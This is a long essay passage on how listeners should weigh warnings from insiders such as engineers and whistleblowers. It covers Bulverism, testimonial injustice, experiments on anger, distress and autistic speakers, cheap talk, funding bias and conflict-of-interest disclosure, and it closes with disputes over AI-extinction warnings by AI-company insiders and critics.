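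A group average is poor evidence about a person whose own work is on file. An engineer who has held her job for ten years has written hundreds of reports, and her employer knows how many were wrong. If she has been as accurate as her colleagues, a study of other people with the trait her critic mentions should barely change anyone's opinion of her. If several of the engineers who call the technology safe have the same trait, the remark may be as much a reason to doubt their judgement as hers.

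This kind of inference has a long history. Hitchcock quotes lectures on rhetoric in which Adam Smith, the economist, discussed the philosopher Lord Shaftesbury. Smith gathered from Shaftesbury's letters that he had a weak constitution, and claimed that people of such a "delicate frame" find abstract reasoning too tiring. Smith had some evidence about Shaftesbury's health, but in the passage he gives none for the link between a feeble body and a feeble mind. He also had little need for the inference, because Shaftesbury had published his philosophy and Smith could criticise it directly.

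### Explaining a belief before refuting it

In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis coined the term "Bulverism" for the habit of explaining why people hold a view without first showing that it is false. He named it after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver. In the passage reprinted by Worldview Bulletin, the five-year-old Bulver hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that you don't need to refute opponents if you can assume they are wrong and explain their error.

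Lewis compared a belief to a sum. If a man thinks he has plenty of money in the bank, going through his accounts will show whether he is right, but studying his hopes will not. If his arithmetic is wrong, psychology may then explain why he made the mistake. In an extract published by Futility Closet (2023), Lewis insists on checking the sum before explaining the error, and calls the explanation a distraction from "the only real issue". A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes the essay's further point that Bulverists try to show that their opponents' beliefs have causes, while their own have reasons.

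The genetic fallacy is judging a claim solely by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accepted the structure because it explained their experiments. Similarly, if an engineer first worries about a machine because of a film, then runs a test that the machine fails, the film is no reason to doubt the test result.

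Lewis's advice is harder to follow when someone else holds the accounts. An outsider who cannot check a warning has to rely on how the insider came to believe it, and philosophers who defend debunking arguments hold that a belief's origin can sometimes undermine it. Richard Joyce, in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. If you discover that your belief came from such a pill, you should suspend it until you can look it up. The discovery removes your reason for holding the belief but does not show that it is false, since Napoleon did lose.

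Guy Kahane's 2011 paper "Evolutionary Debunking Arguments" sets out the general form of a debunking argument. The debunker has to show that some process explains the belief and that this process does not track the truth. To debunk a warning, a critic would have to show that the engineer would have believed in the danger whether or not it existed. The engineer's belief would then be no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1), though it could still be true.

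So Lewis is right about arguments a listener can check, and the debunkers are right about beliefs the listener has to take on trust. Lewis's complaint about causes and reasons applies to both. An insider who says the technology is safe also has a temperament and a history, and therefore a critic who debunks only the worried engineer has not compared the two insiders.

### When prejudice lowers credibility

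Walton's questions can help a listener examine a personal attack, but a prejudiced listener may give prejudiced answers. Peach, in *Piggybacking In?*, argues that a method like Walton's needs to account for social bias. Miranda Fricker calls this problem testimonial injustice, in which prejudice about a speaker's identity leads listeners to give the speaker less credibility than they deserve.

One of Fricker's examples comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge finds her missing boyfriend's rings in Ripley's bathroom and realises that Ripley has killed him. She is right, but the boyfriend's father dismisses her conclusion as female intuition, and so the murderer goes free. Bondy treats the father's reply as an ad hominem that fails because he has no good reason to believe that women misunderstand evidence. For Fricker, the father also wrongs Marge as someone capable of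 knowing things.

If managers dismiss an engineer's report because they think autistic people are irrational, they may be treating her unjustly because of her identity. Calling a whistleblower "rogue" for sharing a memo without permission is different because the complaint concerns what he did, though it may be unfair for other reasons. *A Tale of Two Injustices* (Davis, 2021) distinguishes injustice that targets people for their identity from injustice that targets them for the content of what they contribute. Colleagues who stop trusting an engineer's measurements because she also talks about human extinction might be committing the second kind. But it is not unjust to ask for more evidence of an unlikely event than of a likely one.

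Exposing a prejudice does not always repair the damage. Bondy reports the philosopher Audrey Yap's argument about a woman whose opponent says she cannot reason because she is a typical woman. Nobody in the audience accepts this, but the remark reminds them of a stereotype, and they may then feel that her argument needs more support than before.

Several philosophers dispute Fricker's claim that testimonial injustice requires giving a speaker too little credibility. Luzzi argues in *Testimonial Injustice Without Credibility Deficit (or Excess)* that a hearer can do a speaker an injustice while giving her exactly the credibility she deserves. For example, a manager might distrust an engineer's report because of her accent, when she also happens to be careless with figures. His low opinion of the report is accurate, but only by luck, because he would also have distrusted a careful engineer with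 the same accent.

Others think too much credibility can be unjust. Fricker mostly denies this, arguing that credibility is not a limited good that people have to share out, and that those who get too much of it usually benefit. José Medina replies that credibility is comparative. In *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which both discuss, an all-white jury convicts Tom Robinson, a black man, of a rape he did not commit. The jurors disbelieve Robinson partly by believing his white accusers too readily. Luzzi notes that Emmalon Davis has described another case, in which people call on someone against her will to speak for her whole social group. They treat her as a specimen, though they may think they are honouring her.

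Medina's point is strongest when two people contradict each other about the same fact. If an executive says that a hull passed its scan and an engineer says that nobody scanned it, any extra trust in the executive means less trust in the engineer. Trusting the executive too much about sales need not affect how much people trust her. Picinali (2025), in *Epistemic Injustice in the Criminal Trial*, considers the conditions under which credibility excess and deficit go together. The link matters for warnings because an audience can treat an engineer unfairly without thinking badly of her, by being too impressed with the person who contradicts her.

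*Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) raises a more basic objection to Fricker's rule that hearers should match credibility to the evidence. It argues that following the rule does not rule out some forms of injustice. For example, a manager might match her trust in each engineer to the evidence she has, but unfairly have very little evidence about some of them because she never invites them to present their work.

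None of these theories makes a warning true. A listener who finds that prejudice has lowered an engineer's credibility should restore only what was lost. If the evidence supports a likelihood ratio of 3 and prejudice had cut it to 1.5, the listener should return it to 3, since raising it to 6 out of sympathy would also ignore the evidence.

### Can fear be the right response?

The complaint that someone is too worked up implies a right amount of worry. *The Moralistic Fallacy* (Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, 2000) distinguishes whether an emotion is fitting from whether it is useful or morally good. Fear is fitting if its object really is dangerous, so fear of a bear is fitting even though staying calm may be more useful. Fear can also be out of proportion to the danger, like terror at a wasp.

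It is hard to discredit an engineer's warning by saying she is too afraid. To show that her fear is excessive, a critic first has to know how dangerous the technology is, which is what they disagree about. If the critic says that her fear is excessive because the technology is safe, and that the technology is safe because her warning comes from excessive fear, the argument is circular. The critic needs independent evidence, such as test results or her past record.

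It is easier to ask whether her fear fits what she believes. Someone who sincerely believes there is a 20% chance that everyone will die has an obvious reason to be upset, so composure would need explaining. A calm speaker may have trained herself to stay calm in emergencies, as pilots and surgeons do, grown used to the risk after years of working with it, or be placid by nature. She may also not really believe the figure, or be hiding how she feels. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Coxon's claim that many AI executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, their public calm is poor evidence of what they think.

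A speaker's manner can, at most, help us judge whether she is sincere. If, for example, 60% of people who believe in a coming catastrophe are visibly distressed when they talk about it, and 30% of pretenders can fake distress convincingly, then distress doubles the odds that a speaker is sincere and calm cuts them by a little over two-fifths. Neither changes the chance that a sincere engineer has misread her data.

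Listeners can easily put an engineer in the same position as Wilma on the coal board. If the engineer is upset, they say emotion has clouded her judgement, and if she is calm, they say she cannot really believe her own warning. They could avoid this by deciding before they hear her which manner would make them more confident in the warning, and why.

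## Do emotion and neurodivergence change how the same words are judged?

Researchers can test how much a speaker's manner matters by giving people the same words and changing only who says them or how. The argument then can't explain any difference in how people react. Most of these experiments use mock trials or public debates about science. Anger helps some speakers and hurts others, and calm can look like expertise or a lack of feeling.

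### Anger and distress in court

Peter-Hagene and Salerno (2015), in *One angry woman*, asked students to read the evidence from a real trial of a man accused of killing his wife. Each student chose a verdict, then joined an online discussion with five other jurors, whose comments the researchers had secretly written. Four agreed with the student and one held out for the opposite verdict. The holdout was called either JasonS or AliciaS and, from the second of seven rounds, expressed anger, fear or no emotion. An angry comment might begin "Seriously, this just makes me angry", but the holdout's arguments were the same whatever the name or emotion.

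After each round the students rated their confidence in their own verdict from 0 to 100. Calm and fearful holdouts had no effect on confidence, whether they were named Jason or Alicia. When Jason was angry, the students became significantly less confident, and when Alicia was angry they became more confident. Male and female students reacted alike. The Jury Expert's *Expressing anger increases male jurors' influence but decreases female jurors' influence* (2016) adds that anger made Jason seem more credible and Alicia more emotional, and that these impressions statistically explained the shifts in confidence. The sample was 210 undergraduates, according to UIC Today's *Jurors influenced by gender, emotions, moral outrage*, so only about 35 met each version of the holdout. Groups that small can suggest the direction of the effect but can't measure its size precisely.

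Later experiments point the same way. *Women and African Americans are less influential when they express anger* (Jay, Salerno and Peter-Hagene, 2017) extended the mock-jury experiment to race. *Closing with Emotion* (Salerno, Phalen and Reyes, 2018) used videos of three men and three women giving the same closing statement in a neutral or an angry tone. In one experiment, 273 people each watched one of the 12 videos. According to Arizona State University's *Justice not blind to gender bias* (2018), viewers found the angry men commanding and competent and the angry women shrill and ineffective.

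Distress can have the opposite effect from Alicia's anger. *A meta-analysis of the emotional victim effect for female adult rape complainants* (Nitschke, McKimmie and Vanman, 2019) combined 20 experiments with 3,128 participants. People believed a visibly distressed woman more than one who controlled her feelings, and the effect was small to moderate. If the effect were a Cohen's d of 0.35, a person who saw the distressed version would rate her as more credible than a person who saw the calm version about 60% of the time. Whether people read the account or watched it made no detectable difference. Police officers and judges also showed the effect, although a witness's emotional manner is unrelated to her honesty or accuracy.

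Van Doorn and Kunst (2025) reviewed 32 experiments in *The 'emotional defendant effect'* and found that defendants who expressed emotion also sometimes did better than those who showed none. But the effect depended on the emotion and appeared almost exclusively among students, so it is much less secure than the finding about complainants.

### Why the direction changes

In debates about science, people seem to trust a speaker less when the tone is heated. König and Jucks (2019), in *Hot topics in science communication*, compared neutral with aggressive language, such as calling an opponent's methodological mistakes "really dumb". Participants found the aggressive speaker less trustworthy and his information less credible. Enthusiasm can also make a bad impression. In *Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility*, people who read health advice in an online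 forum found an author who used positive language more manipulative and less sincere than one who wrote neutrally.

One explanation is that audiences expect a certain manner from each role, such as distress from a rape victim or detachment from a scientist, and become suspicious when a speaker departs from it. Hackett, Day and Mohr (2008), in *Expectancy Violation and Perceptions of Rape Victim Credibility*, found that a complainant's expressiveness had no overall effect but did influence some participants, depending on what they expected of a victim. *Are sad children more believable?* describes a rival explanation, that distress arouses compassion, which makes people more inclined to believe. If so, distress should help an engineer less than a victim, because an engineer who warns of a future accident has not yet suffered from it.

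Expectations only partly explain why Jason gained from his anger, because listeners also judge what caused an emotion. The Jury Expert cites research showing that people tend to attribute a man's emotion to his situation and a woman's to her temperament, so a man's anger suggests to listeners that he has noticed something outrageous. Anger is still risky, even for men. *Fret not thyself* compared angry disagreement with calm disagreement and found no evidence that anger persuades, but it did make the speaker seem less competent and less likable. A murder trial may be unusual in giving a juror an obvious reason to be angry.

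The results also depend on what researchers measure. König and Jucks asked what people thought of the speaker and the information, but a reader may well dislike a scientist's tone and still be persuaded that vaccines are safe. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* reports four experiments in which Americans read replies to misinformation about vaccines or genetically modified food. A neutral reply changed attitudes or intentions more than a hostile one in only two of six comparisons, and the average difference was small to trivial. A hostile reply did better than no reply in five of the six.

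An audience may expect an engineer who warns of a catastrophe to be detached, like an expert, or distressed, like a victim. Which they expect may depend on how a journalist introduces her. Researchers could test this by filming actors giving the same warning calmly or with distress, and introducing them to some viewers as researchers and to others as whistleblowers.

### Does advocacy cost scientists their credibility?

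People who raise alarms often also say what should be done, and many scientists fear that this will make them look biased. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this fear in 2014 on more than 1,200 American adults, in a study published in 2017. According to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, each participant read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts by him. The posts ranged from reporting a finding to urging a particular policy.

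ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* reports that Wilson's credibility held up in five of the six versions, as did that of climate scientists in general. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Urging limits on carbon dioxide, a more widely accepted measure, did not detectably reduce his credibility, so people may object to the policy more than to the advocacy. But with about 200 readers for each version, the experiment could have missed a small loss of trust, and one post from a stranger is a mild test. Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed it but warned that it was no "green light" for scientists to say anything they liked (*Public may be more accepting of advocacy*, 2017).

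Taking sides in party politics seems riskier for credibility than advocating a policy. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* found that Donald Trump's supporters trusted the journal Nature less after learning that it had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Their trust in US scientists in general also fell, though considerably less. Biden's supporters showed no detectable increase in trust in scientists. An engineer who ties a safety warning to a party may therefore lower trust in colleagues who never mentioned politics.

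Keeping one's credibility also does not guarantee winning the argument. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, gave 2,856 Americans descriptions of an environmental scientist who endorsed or joined a climate protest. The researchers had predicted that this would reduce support for oil and gas drilling, but it did not.

### How people judge autistic speakers

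The clearest evidence that delivery can outweigh content comes from research on autism. In *Neurotypical Peers are Less Willing to Interact with Those with Autism*, Sasson, Faso and colleagues (2017) filmed 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults of similar age and IQ auditioning for an imaginary television show. They presented about ten seconds of each audition to 214 students as a video, a silent video, a sound recording, a still photograph or a transcript. The students did not know that anyone was autistic.

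The autistic speakers averaged 1.46 and the others 1.76 on a scale from 0 to 3, covering traits such as likeability and the students' willingness to talk to the person. The largest difference by far was in awkwardness (d = 2.96). The autistic speakers were rated worse in every format except the transcript, where the difference was small (d = 0.29) and could easily have been chance. Because there were only 20 speakers in each group, the true difference for transcripts might be anywhere from slightly in the autistic speakers' favour to a d of about 0.9 against them. The experiment shows that most of the bad impression came from looks and voice, but it doesn't rule out that the words contributed.

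In a second experiment, 37 students rated ten photographs of each person, and their opinions did not improve with familiarity. But the students in the first experiment rated autistic speakers as no less trustworthy or intelligent than the others, so finding someone awkward does not necessarily mean disbelieving them.

That may change once listeners have a reason to suspect a lie. In *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility*, Lim, Young and Brewer (2021) left 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic people in a room with an envelope containing $20. Nobody took the money, and everyone truthfully said so in a filmed interview. Each of 1,410 online participants then watched one interview and rated either the speaker's honesty or credibility. They were then told that the speaker was autistic, whether or not this was true, and rated the same person again.

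The table shows how the average for autistic speakers differed from the average for the others.

| Rating (range of scale) | Before the label | After the label |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive (2–12) | 0.86 higher | 0.20 higher |
| Competent (5–35) | 2.49 lower | 1.57 lower |
| Of good character (6–42) | 1.91 lower | 0.48 lower |

The first gap is small, about a twelfth of the scale, but every speaker was telling the truth. Once speakers were labelled as autistic, the differences in perceived deception and character were small enough to be chance, but the difference in perceived competence was not. An autistic engineer who tells an audience about her diagnosis might therefore convince them that she is honest but leave them doubting her ability, which matters more in a technical dispute.

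Participants often said they looked for averted eyes or fidgeting, which many people wrongly take as signs of lying. But the autistic speakers looked away only slightly more (35% of the time, against 29%), and this did not explain the ratings. Trainee psychologists who watched the films thought the autistic speakers were more likely to have some condition, and that overall impression did explain the lower ratings of competence and character. The groups were not closely matched, though, so autism may not be the only cause of the gap. The non-autistic speakers were all university students and half were women, whereas fewer than a third of the autistic speakers were women.

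Lim and colleagues contrast their result with a 2019 experiment by Maras, Crane and others, in which mock jurors found autistic witnesses just as credible as non-autistic ones. Those witnesses were describing a first-aid incident and had no reason to lie. If suspicion explains the difference, an autistic whistleblower is more likely to be disbelieved after the employer alleges a grudge, even falsely.

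Other unusual ways of speaking may harm credibility less. In *Eyewitness testimony by individuals who stammer*, 150 mock jurors watched a witness who stammered or one who did not. They rated the stammering witness slightly less confident (6.25 against 6.78) and slightly more trustworthy (7.62 against 7.30), but neither difference was statistically significant.

### Does neurodivergence affect accuracy?

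None of these experiments tests whether autistic people judge risks well. Some researchers think autistic people reason better than others in certain respects. *Understanding responses of people with ASD in diverse reasoning tasks* describes an experiment by Farmer and colleagues, who offered people pairs of products along with a less attractive third option. Someone who prefers salmon to steak should still prefer it when frogs' legs are added to the menu. Such additions often sway people, but they swayed autistic adults less. Liron Rozenkrantz and colleagues reviewed results of this kind in 2021 and argued that they show "enhanced rationality" in autism.

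The evidence for a general advantage is mixed. Much of it comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *Reasoning on the Autism Spectrum* found that autistic people gave fewer of these tempting wrong answers and more correct ones. But newspapers and websites have made the questions famous, so people may score well because they have seen them before. Many of the early studies were also small or did not match the groups for general ability.

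Bastan, Beck and Surtees (2024), in *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively*, matched 24 autistic adults with 24 non-autistic adults by age, gender and non-verbal reasoning. On a newer, seven-question version of the test, the autistic group typically got two right and the comparison group four, though that difference could be chance. The autistic group also gave significantly more of the tempting wrong answers, yet described themselves as much less intuitive (d = 1.01), which is a reason to distrust studies that only ask people how they think. With 24 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only large differences, so it does not prove that autistic people reason worse. Bastan and colleagues also cite four much larger studies that found no link between autism and measured reasoning style after accounting for general ability.

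Results also conflict on how cautiously autistic people make decisions. In one experiment, participants saw a series of coloured beads and had to work out which of two jars they came from. Autistic teenagers asked to see more beads than others did before deciding. In another experiment, autistic adults decided after a single bead in half the trials.

Solving a puzzle about beads is very different from judging whether a new machine is dangerous, so these studies are no reason to dismiss an autistic engineer's warning or to believe it more readily.

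### Does it affect willingness to speak?

People who notice a problem at work often keep quiet when others have seen it too, because they expect someone else to act or fear looking foolish. Psychologists call this the bystander effect. Hartman and Hartman build on an earlier report that autistic employees are less prone to it and more likely to speak up in *An ethical advantage of autistic employees in the workplace* (2024). They gave 33 autistic and 34 non-autistic employees four short stories about inefficient or unethical conduct, with between one and ten people present. Participants said how likely they would be to act and how much the presence of others affected their decision.

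Participants also answered questions about moral disengagement, the habit of finding excuses for bad behaviour, such as "everyone else does it". The autistic group averaged 1.4 on a five-point scale and the others averaged 1.9. People who made more excuses were less willing to intervene, and this link was about equally strong in both groups.

These results are suggestive at best. The autistic participants were older (36 on average, compared with 23 for the others), and a larger share of them were women. A 36-year-old may speak up more readily because of experience or a more secure job. Hartman and Hartman acknowledge that the groups were small and unmatched, and that people who say they would report a problem may not do so. Yet *Why can't you be normal?*, a 2025 article on neurodivergent scientists, presents the greater willingness to report inefficiencies as an established fact.

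If the finding holds up, it would matter more for interpreting an engineer's silence than her warnings. If a typical engineer warns in 60% of dangerous cases and 20% of safe ones, and a less inhibited engineer warns in 90% and 30%, their warnings are equally strong evidence of danger. But if the chance of danger starts at 5%, the typical engineer's silence lowers it to 2.6%, while the less inhibited engineer's silence lowers it to about 0.7%. A company that gets rid of people who complain too readily would therefore lose the employees whose silence is the strongest evidence of safety.

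### Warners who mute themselves

People may hide emotions that they expect to count against them. In *The Rocky Road from Experience to Expression of Emotions*, about 300 women read a sexist blog post. On average, they rated their anger at 4.97 and the anger they would express at 4.30. The study didn't measure what they actually expressed, but it suggests that an audience may see less anger than a speaker feels.

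Scientists have professional reasons for restraint too. *Advocacy*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes fear of losing credibility with the public from fear of losing it with colleagues. Kotcher's experiment addresses only the public's reaction. Colleagues decide who gets hired and published, so a scientist may have good reason to sound cautious even if the public would accept less caution.

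Restraint can change the content of a warning as well as its tone. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued that climate scientists had tended to err "on the side of least drama". They pointed out that several past projections, especially in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), had underestimated what later happened. They argued that scientists prize objectivity and self-control, and so demand stronger evidence for alarming conclusions than for mild ones. In its 2007 report, for example, the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The figures left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow, because scientists could not yet model it well. The IPCC disclosed the omission, but a reader who remembered only the numbers would have thought 59 centimetres was close to the worst case.

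The pattern has exceptions, such as the wrong warning in the same set of IPCC reports that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. A projection can also be too low because the science was incomplete, even if no one was avoiding drama. Brysse and colleagues make a good case that restraint contributed, but the projections alone cannot show how much.

Muting emotion is most misleading when listeners don't know about it. Suppose engineers who spoke freely would sound alarmed in 80% of dangerous cases and 20% of safe ones. Hearing a calm engineer would then lower a 5% chance of danger to about 1.3%. But if three-quarters of the alarmed engineers hide their feelings, engineers will sound alarmed in only 20% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones. Calm is then common whether or not there is danger, so it lowers the chance only to about 4.2%. A listener who still believes that engineers speak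 freely will estimate the chance of danger at less than a third of what it should be.

Asking more experts does not correct for understatement if they all hold back for the same reason. If ten engineers privately put the chance of an accident at 20% and each says 10% in public, their average is 10%, and their agreement makes the figure look more reliable than it is. If an engineer sounds alarmed despite the pressure to hold back, the alarm deserves as much weight as it would without that pressure. The same is true of a warning given when fear silences half of the other insiders.

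## How much should money and other interests count?

An engineer who tones down a warning to protect her career lets her interests shape what she says, as does an executive who calls his own product safe. Listeners usually know this and discount what they hear, but they rarely know how much to discount it. Economists have worked out an answer for a simple case, where the right discount depends on what the speaker loses by making the statement.

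### Cheap talk and costly signals

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false, and the listener cannot check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows that the further apart the speaker's and listener's interests are, the vaguer the speaker's messages must be for a sensible listener to believe them. If the gap is wide enough, the listener should ignore the speaker.

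Suppose an engineer knows how dangerous a machine is on a scale from 0 to 100, while a regulator knows only that every score is equally likely. The regulator wants precautions that match the danger, and the engineer always wants ten points more. If the regulator believed her exact figures, she would add ten to each. Once he started subtracting ten, she would add twenty, and soon he could learn nothing from her figures.

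A vaguer report can still be honest. Say she calls scores below 30 "low" and scores above it "high". The regulator prepares for the middle of each range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". When the true score is exactly 30, she wants precautions suited to 40, halfway between 15 and 65, so she doesn't mind which word she uses. At any other score, she prefers the precautions that follow from the accurate word, so she has no reason to lie. If she wanted 25 or more extra points, no dividing line would work, because she would always want to say "high" when the score was just below it.

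A listener can therefore learn from a biased speaker, but learns more when the speaker goes against their bias. Here "low" narrows the danger to a range of 30 points, while "high" leaves a range of 70. The listener learns more from reassurance than from an alarm if the speaker is inclined to exaggerate the danger, and more from an alarm if the speaker is an executive who would rather reassure.

A costly signal is an act that supports a claim because it would be too expensive for someone who did not believe the claim. Suppose that resigning in protest costs an engineer $1 million in shares. Perhaps 20% of engineers who think the company is reckless would give that up, compared with 2% of those who don't think so but want to be famous. Her resignation then multiplies the odds that she is sincere by ten. If a competitor offers to replace the shares, perhaps 40% of the first group and 30% of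 the second would leave, so the resignation multiplies the odds by only about 1.3. The strength of the evidence depends on the net cost and on how much more willing a believer is to bear it. Even a ruinous sacrifice is evidence only of sincerity, since people have given up everything for false beliefs.

American courts apply similar reasoning to hearsay, which they normally exclude. Under Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a court may admit the words of someone who cannot testify if they were so damaging to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have said them only if they were true. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a man whom police had caught with cocaine in his car admitted his own part and said the drugs belonged to Williamson. Blaming Williamson may have helped him. The Supreme Court held that the rule covers only the remarks that incriminate the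 speaker, not others made at the same time. Similarly, if an executive admits that her product failed a safety test and adds that her competitors' products are worse, only her admission deserves extra belief.

Ordinary listeners seem to follow the rule too. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams had people read an argument about the powers of the courts, attributed either to a prosecutor or to a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that courts should have less power, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued that they should have more. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017), Adam Berinsky tested corrections of the false story that President Obama's health reform would set up "death panels". The corrections worked best when they came from a Republican politician,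 whose party opposed the reform.

These experiments show what persuades people, which may not be true. Once speakers know that audiences reward them for speaking candidly against their own side, they have a reason to fake that candour.

### What funding does to research

The link between money and conclusions is easiest to measure in medicine. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, as did 10 of the other 75. Barnes and Bero also considered each review's quality, topic, year and whether it was peer reviewed, but only industry affiliation predicted the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4.

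Affiliated authors found no harm 94% of the time, against 13% for the others, which makes them about seven times as likely to do so, not 88 times. The 88 is an odds ratio, and odds ratios become very large when one of the percentages is close to 100. It is also imprecise because only two affiliated reviews reached the opposite conclusion, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to over 470.

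Tobacco money may have changed some authors' minds, or the companies may have sought out people who already had doubts. Either way, readers learn little when a group that almost always reports "no harm" reports it again.

Passive smoking is an extreme case. In the Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) pooled 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who had paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable results 27% more often than the rest and drew favourable conclusions 34% more often. Yet the sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks of method, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments.

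The bias must therefore enter somewhere else. A company can compare its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) found that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of sponsored trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. Their paper's title, *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, lists three results that can't all be right if "beats" means the same thing each time.

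An invented example shows how much a reader should discount a sponsored trial. Suppose half of all new drugs work. Independent trials are favourable for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't, or 50% overall. Sponsored trials are favourable for 92% of the drugs that work and 42% of those that don't, or 67% overall. That is 34% more often than independent trials, the same difference as in the Cochrane review. The table gives the chance that a drug works, given the result of one trial.

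| Who paid for the trial | Favourable result | Unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone independent | 80% | 20% |
| The manufacturer | 69% | 12% |

The manufacturer's good news is still evidence, since it raises the chance from 50% to 69%. Its bad news is stronger evidence than anyone else's, for the same reason that courts admit statements against interest.

A known funding bias is a reason to check a study more closely, and it suggests what to check, such as the dose of the comparison drug or whether any registered trials went unpublished. It cannot show that the study is wrong. Companies mostly test drugs they have some reason to believe in, and many of those drugs work. The makers of leaded petrol paid for most of the research on it, but Kehoe's conclusions were invalidated by his contaminated comparison groups, and would have been even if a charity had funded the study.

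### Does it help to admit a conflict of interest?

The usual remedy is for speakers to declare their interests so that listeners can allow for them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins that they saw only briefly from a distance. Each got a suggestion from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Some of the guessers whose advisers gained from high guesses were told about that incentive.

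Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden incentive to aim high suggested about $20, and those whose incentive was disclosed suggested about $24. Guessers who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration. Their guesses averaged about $18, against $17 for guessers who didn't know about it, and were less accurate. Advisers may have inflated their figures because they expected a discount, or because they felt it was acceptable to exaggerate to a listener who had been warned.

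Later experiments found that disclosing a conflict of interest can also make people more likely to follow biased advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain had advisers who stood to gain by recommending the worse of two lotteries. People who learned of this conflict trusted the advice less but followed it more often, apparently because refusing would now look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private or when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict.

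Disclosure can also do some good. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it tended to turn it down, and their advice improved. So requiring experts to publish their shareholdings may work mainly by persuading some of them to sell.

A listener who learns that an expert has a conflict of interest still doesn't know how much to discount what the expert says. The guessers with the coin jar discounted too little. But in the foot powder experiment, learning of a consultancy reduced support for the researcher as much as a serious flaw in the study did, which is probably too much. The listener needs to estimate what the expert would have said without the money, and that estimate usually has to come from someone else who has seen the evidence.

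### What a warner can gain

People who raise alarms have interests too, and the SEC's awards are only the most obvious example. The journalist Brian Deer later reported that Andrew Wakefield, the doctor who led the original study linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, had received more than £400,000 from lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's makers. That was a good reason to examine his work closely. But the large studies that found no link would be equally strong evidence against his claim if he had been paid nothing.

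Most rewards for warning about technology are less direct. A researcher may gain an audience, a book contract or a post at an organisation whose donors share the worry. Approval from colleagues can matter more than any of these. At a company where most people think AI is dangerous, an employee might find it awkward to say it isn't.

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. He added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, which means getting an AI far more capable than people to reliably do what they intend, and is not clearly on track to get one. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports both remarks. The first may have done him little harm among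 his peers and could even have raised his standing with them. The second deserves more weight because it is an admission about the work he leads, made while his employer was preparing to sell shares.

The same test applies to people who raise alarms and to executives: would they have said the same thing if the technology were safe? A lifelong campaigner might well have. Someone who changed sides and lost friends over it probably would not have, although people who change sides can also gain new admirers.

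### The claim that extinction warnings are marketing

The best-known argument about interests in the AI debate is that companies warn of human extinction because it makes their products look powerful. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the industry, made it in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She said that leaders such as Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic market faulty and unreliable systems as "superintelligent". In her view, they also lobby to police themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Two days before the interview, several of these companies' leaders had joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards (Goodman, *The Real Existential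 Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, 2026).

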